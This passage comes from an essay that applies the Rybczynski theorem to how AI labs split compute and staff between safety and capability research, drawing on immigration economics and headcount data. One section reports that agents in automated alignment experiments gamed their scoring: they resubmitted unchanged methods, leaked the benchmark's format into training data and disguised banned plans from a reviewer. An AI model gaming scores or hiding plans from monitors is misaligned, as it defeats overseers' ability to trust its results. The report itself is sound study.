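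Long experiments are a further difficulty. Chen and colleagues say their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each one took about half an hour to train and had a fixed test. Agents can't try ideas that quickly when a test has to follow an agent through days of work, so Chen and colleagues expect alignment to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capability. Such tests also need more chips, so the difference in compute use between the two fields might shrink.

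### What automated alignment research has achieved

In 2025, AI systems mostly helped with narrower parts of safety research, such as creating test environments and monitoring other models' outputs for bad behaviour. By 2026, agents were proposing and testing their own methods. The April experiment on weak supervision described earlier, in which agents closed nearly all of a performance gap, used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Decoder, each copy had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, and the copies shared findings on a forum and sent results to a scoring server.

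Anthropic says the system "turns compute into alignment progress" and suggests that thousands of agents in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. But the result came from very small models, with about 4 billion parameters in the stronger one and half a billion in the weaker one. NeuronFeed reports that the best method closed 94 percent of the gap on mathematics tasks but only 47 percent on coding. The lower coding result and the method's poor transfer to production-scale models suggest that fast progress on a scored problem may be weak evidence of progress on the problem the score is meant to measure.

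For their broader August experiment, Chen and colleagues chose ten alignment failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper proposing a method, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result and rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

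The agents never saw the test questions, and one benchmark for each failure was hidden from them entirely. The top-scoring methods beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods the team selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method did better on all seven failures that these ideas covered, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea. But the agents had an advantage, because they could revise their methods repeatedly while the people never saw how their ideas performed. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead was luck.

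A second comparison better tests whether agents need people. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well, so an experienced researcher's suggestion added nothing measurable on problems with a clear score. But people had chosen the failures to work on and the benchmarks, and when the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, their methods did not generalise.

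The agents often used similar methods. To reduce sycophancy, 98 percent trained the model on better answers it had generated itself, and to reduce power seeking, 95 percent used the same family of techniques. This fits the warning that agents' research will be highly correlated. The similarity did not hurt their scores here, but if that family of techniques had a hidden flaw, nearly all the attempts would have shared it.

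Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, which could score higher by chance. In others, agents copied the benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a banned plan so the reviewer wouldn't recognize it. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents made little effort to avoid detection. An agent that tried to hide its cheating could be much harder to catch.

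The most practical test used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, spent about 60 hours testing more than 50 sets of training data on it. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, raised the early version's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The score covers only the ten failures that Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the result doesn't show that the two versions were almost equally safe overall.

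These experiments use few chips in total, but they take so little human time that they are very compute-intensive in the theorem's sense. More compute will probably increase the output of this kind of safety research. Research on vaguer problems still depends on people. Anthropic gives this as a reason for automation, since an hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem can't go to "vaguer, riskier bets". But researchers may not move to those bets when agents take over their well-specified safety work. Capability teams with their own agents also need people who can choose good questions and judge the results, and may be able to pay them more.

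## Tests of the theorem in trade and immigration

Economists have tested Rybczynski's mechanism mostly on immigration, because it can change a region's workforce quickly and there are good records of who works where. If the theorem holds, industries that rely most on the newcomers' skills should expand while the others shrink, and relative wages and each industry's mix of workers should stay the same. Most of these studies treat workers with different amounts of schooling as different inputs, so an influx of one kind of worker corresponds to the new compute in the invented lab.

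### How US states absorbed new workers

Hanson and Slaughter (1999), in *Labor-Market Adjustment in Open Economies*, studied 14 large US states between 1980 and 1990, using data on four education groups and 40 industries. Education levels rose faster in some states than in others. The share of the workforce that had not finished high school fell by 12.8 percentage points in North Carolina but by only 1.3 in California, where immigrants went from 33 to 54.5 percent of that group.

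Their accounting starts from the fact that the number of workers an industry employs equals its output times the workers it needs per unit of output. The change in a group's employment over the decade therefore has two parts, each added up over all industries:

Change in workers = (average workers per unit × change in output) + (change in workers per unit × average output)

The first part comes from changes in what the state produces and the second from changes in technique. Some changes in technique, such as the spread of computers, happened everywhere. Hanson and Slaughter therefore calculated the change expected if each industry in a state had changed its technique as the same industry did in the rest of the country, and treated the rest of the change as specific to the state.

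In California, for example, the share of total employment held by people who had not finished high school fell by 1.0 percentage point. Changes in output alone would have raised their share by 2.9 points, but changes in technique lowered it by 3.9. If Californian industries had changed their techniques as industries in other states did, those changes would have lowered it by 8.2 points. California's own adjustment therefore added back 4.3 points, more than in any other state in the study.

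Across the 14 states, nationwide changes in technique absorbed the most workers. Hanson and Slaughter subtracted these workers, along with those absorbed by industries that sell mainly to local customers, such as shops and hospitals. They then compared the remaining change in the supply of workers with the change in output of industries that sell more widely. A ratio of 1 would mean that output changes absorbed all of the remaining change, and the median was 1.07. State-specific changes in technique played a small part.

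This result is weaker support for the theorem than it looks, because the ratio can be 1 even if the mix of industries never changes. Suppose no state's workforce changes and every industry doubles its output per worker. By the formula above, subtracting the nationwide change in technique makes it look as if three quarters of the workforce had become available for new jobs, and the doubled output exactly absorbs those workers, so the ratio is 1. An earlier working paper by Hanson and Slaughter, *The Rybczynski Theorem, Factor-Price Equalization, and Immigration*, also supported the theorem, concluding that changes in states' output mix broadly matched changes in their workforces.

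Hanson and Slaughter acknowledge that the accounting also can't show whether the arrival of workers made industries expand or expanding industries attracted the workers. California, which had the largest immigrant share in every education group, fits the theorem poorly for its least-educated workers. Traded output absorbed only 1.0 of the 2.45 points left to explain, and state-specific technique absorbed the rest.

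Hanson and Slaughter's second test compares production techniques directly. If the theorem holds, states with different workforces should use the same techniques to produce different mixes of goods. For all 91 pairs of states, they compared how many workers of each kind an industry needed per unit of output. Identical techniques would give a slope of 1 between the two states' requirements, and the slope was between 0.94 and 1.06.

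However, this test allows each kind of worker to be more productive in one state than in another. Suppose every Californian industry used 20 percent more of the least-educated workers per unit of output than the same industry in Ohio, only because California had more of them. The test would treat those workers as less productive in California and find that the techniques matched. It therefore can't detect when all industries use more of whichever workers are plentiful.

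### Russian immigration to Israel

The most promising case for testing the theorem was Israel after the Soviet Union relaxed its emigration rules in late 1989. By 1996, 670,000 people had arrived, increasing the labour force by 14 percent (Gandal, Hanson and Slaughter, 2002, *Technology, Trade, and Adjustment to Immigration in Israel*). Of the newcomers in the labour force that year, 61 percent had more than 12 years of schooling, compared with 40 percent of other Israelis. Israel had free-trade agreements with Europe and the United States and produced only 0.2 percent of the world's output, so it could sell more of almost anything without affecting world prices.

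Gandal and colleagues applied the same kind of accounting to 19 industries from 1980 to 1996, using changes in American techniques as a proxy for worldwide changes in technology. The table shows their results for 1989 to 1996, in percentage points of total employment.

| Education | Change in employment share | Due to output | Due to worldwide technique | Due to Israeli technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
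| Less than high school | −6.7 | +7.9 | −9.9 | −4.7 |
| High school | −1.0 | +5.3 | −4.7 | −1.6 |
| Some college | +4.2 | +3.6 | +2.4 | −1.8 |
| College degree | +3.5 | +2.9 | +0.6 | −0.1 |

Every figure in the output column is positive because output per worker grew, so the differences between rows matter more than the signs. According to the theorem, output should have shifted towards industries that employ educated people, but it shifted the other way, even after allowing for the sizes of the groups.

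One reason is that the immigrants needed somewhere to live. Construction, which employed the fewest educated workers relative to its size, grew from 5.7 to 7.2 percent of the economy, while government, which employed the most, shrank. But industries that could export their products also shifted slightly towards less-educated workers, and housing doesn't explain that.

Israel absorbed its educated workers through changes in production techniques. The pay advantage of educated workers rose, so a fall in their relative pay does not explain why employers hired more of them. Gandal and colleagues conclude that new technology, mostly from abroad, raised demand for educated workers by more than immigration raised the supply. In their view, technological change can outweigh even a large supply shock of the kind Rybczynski described.

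The accounting compares Israel before and after the immigrants arrived, so it doesn't prove that immigration had no effect on the mix of industries. Without the immigrants, educated workers would have been scarcer, and the industries that rely on them might have grown even more slowly.

### Jobs that serve only local customers

Two later studies come closer to that second comparison because they cover many regions that received different numbers of immigrants. Simply comparing those regions would still mislead, since immigrants go where jobs are growing. Both studies therefore predict each region's arrivals using earlier settlement patterns of immigrants from the same countries, which are less likely to depend on current local demand.

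*Tradability and the Labor-Market Impact of Immigration* (Burstein, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to 722 American commuting zones, groups of counties that share a local labour market. It follows 50 occupations from 1980 to 2012 and divides them into two equal groups by how easily the work could be done abroad. For instance, textile production and housekeeping both employ many immigrants, but only textiles can easily be sold elsewhere.

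Suppose immigrants who can work in textiles or housekeeping arrive in Los Angeles. A textile factory can expand and sell the extra cloth in other regions at nearly the old price, so it still has a reason to employ native-born workers alongside the newcomers. Housekeepers have to find extra customers within Los Angeles, so they have to charge less. Their pay falls, and native-born workers move to other jobs.

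In Burstein and colleagues' model, whether native-born workers move into or out of the jobs that employ many immigrants depends on two elasticities. The first measures how much more of an occupation's output customers buy when its price falls, and the second measures how easily employers substitute immigrants for native-born workers. Native-born workers move in if the first is larger and out if the second is. With fixed prices, the first is infinite, so native-born workers always move in, as Rybczynski's result implies. The rule has the same form as the comparison of σD with σ in the invented lab.

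Native-born workers moved out of jobs with mainly local customers. Burstein and colleagues' estimates imply that immigration to Los Angeles reduced native-born employment in housekeeping by about 18 percent for people without a college degree and 21 percent for those with one, relative to firefighting, which employed few immigrants. Among the more traded occupations, native-born workers moved neither in nor out.

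The pay data support this explanation. Among the more traded occupations, total pay grew faster in those that employed many immigrants, as it would if employers could sell the extra output without cutting prices much. This did not happen among the local occupations, which suggests that lower prices offset the extra work.

So the theorem is more accurate where prices change less, but even the more traded jobs don't show its full effect. Among those jobs, native-born workers did not move towards the ones that immigrants entered. The two elasticities were about equal, so the forces roughly cancelled out.

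### Firms that changed their technology

American factories invested heavily in automation in the 1980s and 1990s, and the machines mainly replaced the least-skilled workers. *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity* (Lewis 2011) found that immigration slowed this automation. Factories adopted significantly less machinery per unit of output in metropolitan areas where the supply of less-skilled workers grew faster. An earlier paper, *Immigration, Skill Mix, and the Choice of Technique*, compared factories within the same narrow industries and also found less automation where less-skilled workers were plentiful.

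These factories absorbed workers by doing without machines, so the region did not have to make more of one product and less of another. This may also explain part of California's unusual result, although Hanson and Slaughter suggested that the state had adopted technologies that favour skilled workers before other states did.

Lewis (2012), in *Immigration and Production Technology*, reports that allowing for such links between machinery and skill reduces the simulated effect of immigration on relative wages by 40 percent. So a small change in wages does not by itself confirm Rybczynski's mechanism.

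*How Do Industries and Firms Respond to Changes in Local Labor Supply?* (Dustmann and Glitz, 2015), the other study of many regions, measures how much each kind of adjustment contributed. It uses West German social security records from 1985 to 1995, which cover firms of every size in 204 local labour markets, including firms that opened or closed. It measures firm size by employment, so rising output per worker can't create a false match as it can in the American data.

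In traded industries, 71 percent of the adjustment to immigration took place inside existing firms, which employed more of the kind of worker that had become plentiful. Only 14 percent came from the growth of firms that already relied on those workers, and this estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. Firms opening and closing accounted for the other 15 percent. In manufacturing alone, changes within firms accounted for 51 percent of the adjustment, and the growth of firms that already relied on those workers accounted for 15 percent, which is clearly above zero.

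Wages help explain the change within firms. When immigration increased the supply of a skill group by 1 percent, the group's relative pay fell by about 0.4 percent in industries that serve local customers but hardly at all in traded industries. Firms in traded industries therefore had little financial reason to hire more of these workers. Dustmann and Glitz infer that these firms changed their technology, including how they organised work.

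### Telling the explanations apart

The theorem and competing theories can all explain how a region employs more of one kind of worker without a large fall in pay. Economists need data on output, production techniques and prices together to tell these explanations apart.

| Explanation | Mix of products | Use of the growing input within each kind of production | Its relative pay | Relative price of products that rely on it |
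|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rybczynski's mechanism | Shifts towards products that rely on it | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Local prices adjust | Shifts less | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Technology favours the growing input | May not shift | Rises | May stay the same or rise | May not change |

Data on where people work are not enough to test the theorem. Suppose the invented lab gets 10 percent more compute and gives every researcher 10 percent more, so that capability researchers have 22 units each and safety researchers have 4.4. The lab is using all 1,680 new units but still has 800 capability researchers and 200 safety researchers, so headcounts would not show any change.

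A shift between kinds of work can also be mistaken for a change in technique when the categories are broad. Suppose, as before, that the lab's 200 safety researchers are 100 theorists with 1 unit of compute each and 100 testers with 7. The lab then gets 300 more units, and 50 theorists become testers. Each job still uses the same compute per person, but the average safety researcher now has 5.5 units instead of 4. The lab has adjusted as Rybczynski described, but within safety research. In data divided only into "safety" and "capability", it would look as if safety research had become more compute-intensive and nobody had moved.

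Dustmann and Glitz found this problem in the German data. Among traded firms that existed throughout the period, they attributed less than 1 percent of the adjustment to changes in the mix of production using broad industries, 4 percent using narrower industries and 17 percent using individual firms. These estimates are imprecise, but the pattern is clearer in manufacturing alone, where the figures are 12, 16 and 17 percent. Even firm data may understate the theorem's role, since they miss shifts between products within a firm.

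These studies can't provide elasticities for AI research because they concern workers with different skills, not people and chips, and the shocks were much smaller and slower than a fourfold rise in compute within a year. But most of the German adjustment happened inside firms that kept operating, so it is risky to assume that most new compute must be absorbed by researchers changing fields.

Their methods would also be hard to apply to AI labs. Burstein and colleagues could compare hundreds of places with different amounts of immigration, whereas there are only a few leading AI labs and their compute has grown at the same time. If every lab responded by giving each researcher more compute, Hanson and Slaughter's method would count this as an industry-wide change in technique and subtract it before the analysis of individual labs.

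## Safety research as compute grew, and how to test the claim

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Available counts show more safety researchers now than in 2022, whereas the simplest version of the theorem predicts that so much extra compute would have left far fewer.

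### Counting safety researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), the main field-wide count, estimates that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Of these, 300 were technical researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025, and the rest worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The technical figures matter more here because the theorem concerns people who could do capability research instead. A web search in late 2026 found no update that used the same method.

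McAleese listed the organisations that do safety work and made "an intuitive guess" at the number of staff at each, based on its team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. Growth from 300 to 600 technical researchers in three years is 26 percent a year. But the two totals come from different lists, and the newer one includes organisations that the older one missed. The organisations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 account for 386 people. If they had the same number in 2022, growth was only 16 percent a year. They have probably hired since then, so the true rate is probably between 16 and 26 percent.

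About 40 percent of the technical researchers on the 2025 list work at organisations founded in 2023 or later, such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together account for only 90. The count therefore mostly covers people outside the companies that received the new compute.

The figures for the labs are also probably too low. McAleese counted teams that work on safety full-time and acknowledges that many other staff may do some safety work. One reader of the post thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 listed. Another noticed that each revision had added people who had already been in the field for years, and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100 percent. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people focused on AI safety might fit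 on one transatlantic flight, which would hold a few hundred.

Some of the non-technical figures may be too high. A commenter on McAleese's earlier post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), said the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, had well under 10 researchers focused on safety. The 2025 list gives it 20.

### Capability researchers and published papers

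No comparable public count of capability researchers exists, so the labs' total staff is the nearest substitute. The Information reported that during 2023 OpenAI grew from 375 employees to 770 and Anthropic from 85 to 300. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that staff numbers grow 2-fold a year at OpenAI, 2.4-fold at Anthropic and 1.4-fold at DeepMind. In 2026, OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 people to 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*.

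Many of the new employees are not researchers. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up only 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI in March, while sales and related work made up 31 and 28 percent. Safety's share of all staff can therefore be misleading. Suppose a lab has 770 employees, including 500 researchers, 50 of whom work on safety. It then grows to 4,500 employees, including 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom work on safety. Safety's share of all staff falls from 6.5 to 2.2 percent, but its share of researchers stays at 10 percent.

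Conference papers allow a fairer comparison because the same method can count both safety research and other research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three largest machine-learning conferences in the data. The number about safety rose from 48 in 2022 (1.0 percent of accepted papers) to 744 in 2025 (6.1 percent). The first two conferences of 2026 accepted 999 safety papers (8.3 percent).

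*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found almost the same rise at ten conferences, from 0.5 percent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. The two studies are not fully independent, because both used DeepSeek models as classifiers and the same three conferences supplied 59 percent of Silva's papers. Silva also classified a sample with a model from a different family. The two models' labels matched closely on which papers to examine further, but less closely on whether safety or ethics was a main aim.

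| Measure | Multiplied each year by | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute, 2023 to 2025 | about 4 | Epoch AI |
| All staff at Anthropic | 2.4 | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |
| All staff at OpenAI | 2 | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |
| All staff at Google DeepMind | 1.4 | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |
| Technical staff at safety organisations, 2022 to 2025 | 1.16 to 1.26 | Calculated from McAleese |
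| Papers on other topics at three conferences, 2022 to 2025 | 1.32 | Calculated from *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* |
| Safety papers at the same conferences, 2022 to 2025 | 2.5 | Calculated from *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* |

In the last three rows, safety papers multiplied much faster than other papers, even though safety organisations hired more slowly than machine learning as a whole expanded. This is because people outside those organisations wrote most of the new papers. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. McAleese's count misses most of the other authors. Some of them are probably new to research, but others must have worked on different topics before. So some researchers seem to have moved towards safety while compute was growing fastest, which is the opposite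 of what the theorem predicts.

The rise is much smaller under broader definitions of safety. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counts papers on responsible AI, which also covers topics such as fairness and privacy, and finds a 29 percent increase between 2023 and 2024, while safety papers in the narrower sense more than tripled. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research worldwide, also uses a very broad definition. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that the number of safety articles grew by 312 percent between 2018 and 2023 but still made up only about 2 percent of AI research.

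Published papers are a poor measure of how many researchers inside the labs work on safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that about 20 percent of companies' papers on generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025 concerned safety and reliability, compared with 14 percent of academic papers. But companies have commercial reasons to keep capability results secret, and a lab that stops publishing them will raise safety's share of its papers without moving any researchers into safety work. *How much of AI labs' research is safety?* tracks each lab's output over time by classifying titles, but it may overstate safety's share at OpenAI and Anthropic. Its data for those two labs come from company websites, where safety work may get more prominence, while its data for DeepMind come from an index of papers.

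### The 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise to protect safety research from competition for chips. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. The company also urged machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment to switch to the field.

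Kahn (2024), who spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI never delivered the compute. The team received a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. The team could ask for extra chips between reviews, but executives routinely refused. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then disbanded the team and gave its remaining members, about 25 people, other jobs in the company.

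One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the last year. The difference matters for the theorem. Twenty-five people were about 3 percent of the 770 employees OpenAI had in late 2023, and perhaps 6 percent of its researchers. If that team had received 20 percent of the company's compute, its members would have used several times as much per person as their colleagues. The theorem would then predict that further compute would draw people into alignment research. At 5 percent a year, the team and the rest of the company would have used roughly similar amounts per person, and the prediction could have gone either way. (OpenAI expected other teams to contribute too, so these shares are only rough.)

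Even if OpenAI had fully honoured its pledge, the promised computing power would soon have been a small share of its total. OpenAI was using the equivalent of roughly 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023. If it had secured that many when it made the pledge, a fifth would be 20,000, or 1.2 percent of the 1.7 million it was using two years later.

The episode partly fits the theorem's prediction, since a safety team shrank at a company whose compute was growing quickly. But the theorem assumes that chips go where they add the most value and that researchers leave because capability teams can pay more. In Kahn's account, managers rationed the chips, and people left partly because they had lost trust in the leadership. Most of Kahn's sources said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever joined a failed attempt to remove Altman as chief executive, though one said the trouble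 had started earlier. Internal politics may therefore have mattered more than the relative value of the two kinds of research.

### Later changes at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under a single vice president, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, announced his departure. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) notes that the reorganization was the second in less than two years to place OpenAI's safety teams under a research leader.

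The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) found that the two sides agreed on most of the facts. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. Counting safety researchers by team name would therefore show a large fall even if the number of people doing the work had not changed.

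Around the start of October, OpenAI also fired three safety researchers. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers said their dismissal would make others afraid to raise concerns. On either account, the firings had little to do with compute.

These events show that OpenAI's safety teams have been unstable, but not whether the company has fewer safety researchers than in 2023. McAleese lists 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI in 2025, fewer than the 25 who remained on the Superalignment team a year earlier, but the 15 is an outsider's guess. Less has been reported about the other labs, and what happened at OpenAI may not be typical.

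### Which outcome the record fits

The total number of people working on AI safety did not fall. The strict form of the theorem fits the evidence poorly, even after allowing for hiring. Under the theorem, a hypothetical lab that doubled its staff while its compute quadrupled would have no safety researchers left after a year. OpenAI grew at about those rates and still has safety researchers.

Safety's share of researchers is harder to judge. It very probably rose among authors at the main conferences, but it may well have fallen at the leading labs, since safety organisations grew by about a fifth a year while the labs doubled in size. The inference about the labs assumes that their own safety teams grew no faster than safety organisations outside them, which nobody has measured.

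Safety research could also have grown more slowly than it would have done with less compute. Nothing in the record rules this out, because other things were pushing the numbers up at the same time:

- Philanthropic money paid for many of the new organisations. It explains less of the growth in papers. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest philanthropic funder in the conference data, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 of the 2,328 safety papers, or 5 percent.
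- The whole field of machine learning grew. Papers on other topics more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, so safety research would have grown considerably even with a constant share.
- Some researchers may have relabelled their work. Interpretability, attacks on language models and alignment training make up 72 percent of Silva's safety papers, and all three are close to ordinary machine learning. Work on controlling untrusted models, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk makes up 1.3 percent.

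Public interest in AI also surged after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the biggest jump in safety's share of papers came soon after, between 2023 and 2024. The labs' compute may have contributed to that jump, because they used it to train the language models that outside researchers now study. More compute at OpenAI could therefore draw people into safety research at universities while drawing them out of it at OpenAI.

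### What each mechanism predicts

Data on headcounts, pay and compute use can together rule out some of these explanations, though headcounts alone can't separate them. The table shows what should happen to a lab with a fixed number of researchers. The lab's compute rises in the first five rows, and only its preferences change in the next two. "Pay" means researchers' pay relative to the rent on chips.

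| Mechanism | Safety headcount | Safety's compute share | Pay | Compute per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rybczynski effect at a constant relative price | Falls a lot | Falls a lot | Unchanged | Unchanged within each field |
| Relative price adjusts, σD above σ | Falls somewhat | Falls somewhat | Rises | Rises in both fields |
| Relative price adjusts, σD below σ | Rises somewhat | Rises somewhat | Rises | Rises in both fields |
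| New chips tied to capability work | Falls | Falls | Rises | Rises in both fields |
| Chips move but researchers can't | Unchanged | Falls | Rises most in capability work | Rises in both fields |
| Lab values safety work more | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises in both fields |
| Lab values capability work more | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls in both fields |
| Agents replace researchers | Either | Either | Falls once agents can do the whole job | Rises for each remaining person |

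The first five rows assume that safety research uses less compute per researcher than capability research, but new chips tied to capability work would pull people out of safety even if that assumption were false. In the two rows on changed preferences, the predictions about pay and compute per researcher also depend on this assumption.

A safety team can shrink because of the Rybczynski effect or because the lab cares less about safety, and the team's size alone doesn't show which happened. When a lab's preferences shift towards capability research, demand shifts towards chips, so researchers' pay falls relative to chip rents and each team uses less compute per researcher. The Rybczynski effect leaves both relative pay and each team's compute per researcher unchanged.

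Some rows have identical signs. If a lab's compute and its safety team both grow, the lab may be responding to scarcer safety work (σD below σ), or it may value safety more for another reason, such as a new law. Pay and compute use would look much the same in both cases. Only an increase in compute with an outside cause could distinguish the two explanations.

The compute that agents run on raises compute per person even if experiments stay the same size, so a lab's data would have to separate compute for agents from compute for experiments. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

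### A new cluster at one lab

When one lab gets a large new data centre, its compute jumps while its rivals' grows at the usual pace, so the rivals can serve as the comparison group. Suppose the share of researchers working on safety falls from 20 to 15 percent at that lab over the following six months, and from 20 to 18 percent at its rivals. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, a fall of 3 percentage points.

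The best outcome measure would be monthly safety headcount as a share of all researchers. Epoch AI's explorer of chip users gives compute for five leading labs, but only for December of each year, which is too infrequent to show when a cluster arrived. Epoch AI also archives job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI daily, which is frequent enough, but the postings show whom a lab hopes to hire rather than who works there. Denain and Hutcheson note that one listing might lead to ten hires or none.

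The main threat to this test is that labs choose when to buy compute. A lab that plans to concentrate on capability research will order more chips and hire capability researchers before they arrive. The share of its researchers working on safety would then fall even if the chips had no effect. Unexpected delays could help isolate the effect of the chips. If two labs ordered similar clusters and a late power connection delayed one by six months, the delay would probably be unrelated to either lab's research plans.

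Rivals are also an imperfect comparison. If OpenAI fills its new cluster by hiring safety researchers from Anthropic, Anthropic's safety share falls too, so the comparison understates the effect. With only five labs, the one that gets the new cluster would show the largest fall by chance one time in five. Researchers would need several cluster openings before they could trust the result.

The expected effect might also be small. In the Cobb-Douglas version of the invented lab, doubling compute with σD at 2 reduced the safety team from 200 people to 167. A reorganisation like OpenAI's in July 2026 could easily move more than 33 people between categories.

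### Chip controls in China

The United States began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. If more compute draws researchers out of safety work, a shortage of compute in China should draw researchers there into it, or at least slow their departure. Chinese developers do face a shortage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined.

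The publication data give the claim only weak support. According to ETO's *AI safety*, the number of English-language safety articles with a Chinese author grew by 365 percent between 2019 and 2024, compared with 139 percent for Germany and 66 percent for the United States. But the period starts three years before the controls, and the figures leave out articles published only in Chinese. They also don't show whether safety's share of Chinese AI research rose, since every branch of the field could have grown quickly.

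A better test would compare researchers within China. Before October 2022, some groups trained large models on American chips, while others did work that needed few chips. If the theorem holds, the first groups should have shifted towards safety after the export controls, relative to the second. The outcome would be the share of each researcher's papers that are about safety, measured yearly from several years before 2022 to check that both kinds of group had been following the same trend.

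The main threat to this test is that the controls changed more than the amount of compute. They gave Chinese developers a strong reason to study how to get more from each chip, so a researcher who lost access to large experiments might have moved to efficiency research instead of safety. China also introduced rules for generative AI in 2023, which could have increased demand for safety work. And some groups could still rent chips abroad or use Chinese ones, so the controls may have reduced their compute much less than expected.

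Even a clear result could fit either the theorem or the specific-factors model. The controls apply to the most powerful chips, which matter most for training large models. If those chips are mainly useful for capability work, the specific-factors model also predicts that losing them would push people towards safety, whichever field uses more compute per person.

### Compute grants for universities

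Governments also give academics time on AI chips. The United States, for example, has run a pilot of its National AI Research Resource since January 2024. When such a programme gets more good applications than it can support, the groups that narrowly miss out are a natural comparison for those that narrowly succeed. Myers compared medical researchers in a similar way.

The test would measure the share of each group's research time that goes to safety over the next two years, or the share of its papers if there are no records of time. The constant-price version of the theorem should fit a small university group better than a large lab, and it also predicts the largest effect. In the example of the invented lab, 10 percent more compute reduced safety's share from 20 to 9.5 percent.

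There would be enough groups to detect an effect of that size. Suppose that 200 groups win and 200 narrowly lose, and that safety's share typically varies between groups by about 30 percentage points. Chance would then move the estimate by less than about 6 points 95% of the time, so a fall of 10 points would be distinguishable from chance but a fall of 3 would not.

The greatest threat to the test comes from conditions attached to the grant. A group that wins compute for a particular project has to use it on that project, so the result mostly shows which proposals the reviewers liked. A programme that favours safety proposals could make extra compute seem to increase safety research. The test therefore needs grants that winners can use for anything, or at least a record of what each group was working on before it applied. Groups can also hire students when they get more compute, so whoever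 runs the test would have to track total staff too.

This is probably the most convincing of the three tests for whether extra compute shifts researchers at all. But it can't measure how much more a leading lab would value safety work as that work became scarcer, and that change may decide the outcome at the leading labs.

### What labs would have to publish

Quarterly reports from each lab would allow a better test of the claim than any existing count if they gave the number of safety researchers, the total number of researchers, the research compute used for safety, and total research compute. If the definition of safety stayed the same, these figures would also provide the share of researchers working on safety, which is not yet available to compare with Anthropic's 6 percent. Reporting how many researchers moved between safety and other work during the quarter would help separate real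 moves from relabelling. If a lab reported a smaller safety team but no transfers or departures, it had probably only changed its categories.

Proposals to verify how labs use compute would supply part of this. The log that Dean and Larsen propose would record when each research job ran, so an auditor could compare the weeks before and after a new cluster opened without waiting for a year-end estimate. They suggest that companies first publish the results in the safety frameworks that California law requires, and later in financial disclosures, where false statements carry more serious penalties. Lifland warns that auditors would also have to check that a company has no hidden compute. If hidden chips mostly did capability research, safety's share of compute would look too high, which would distort a test of the theorem.

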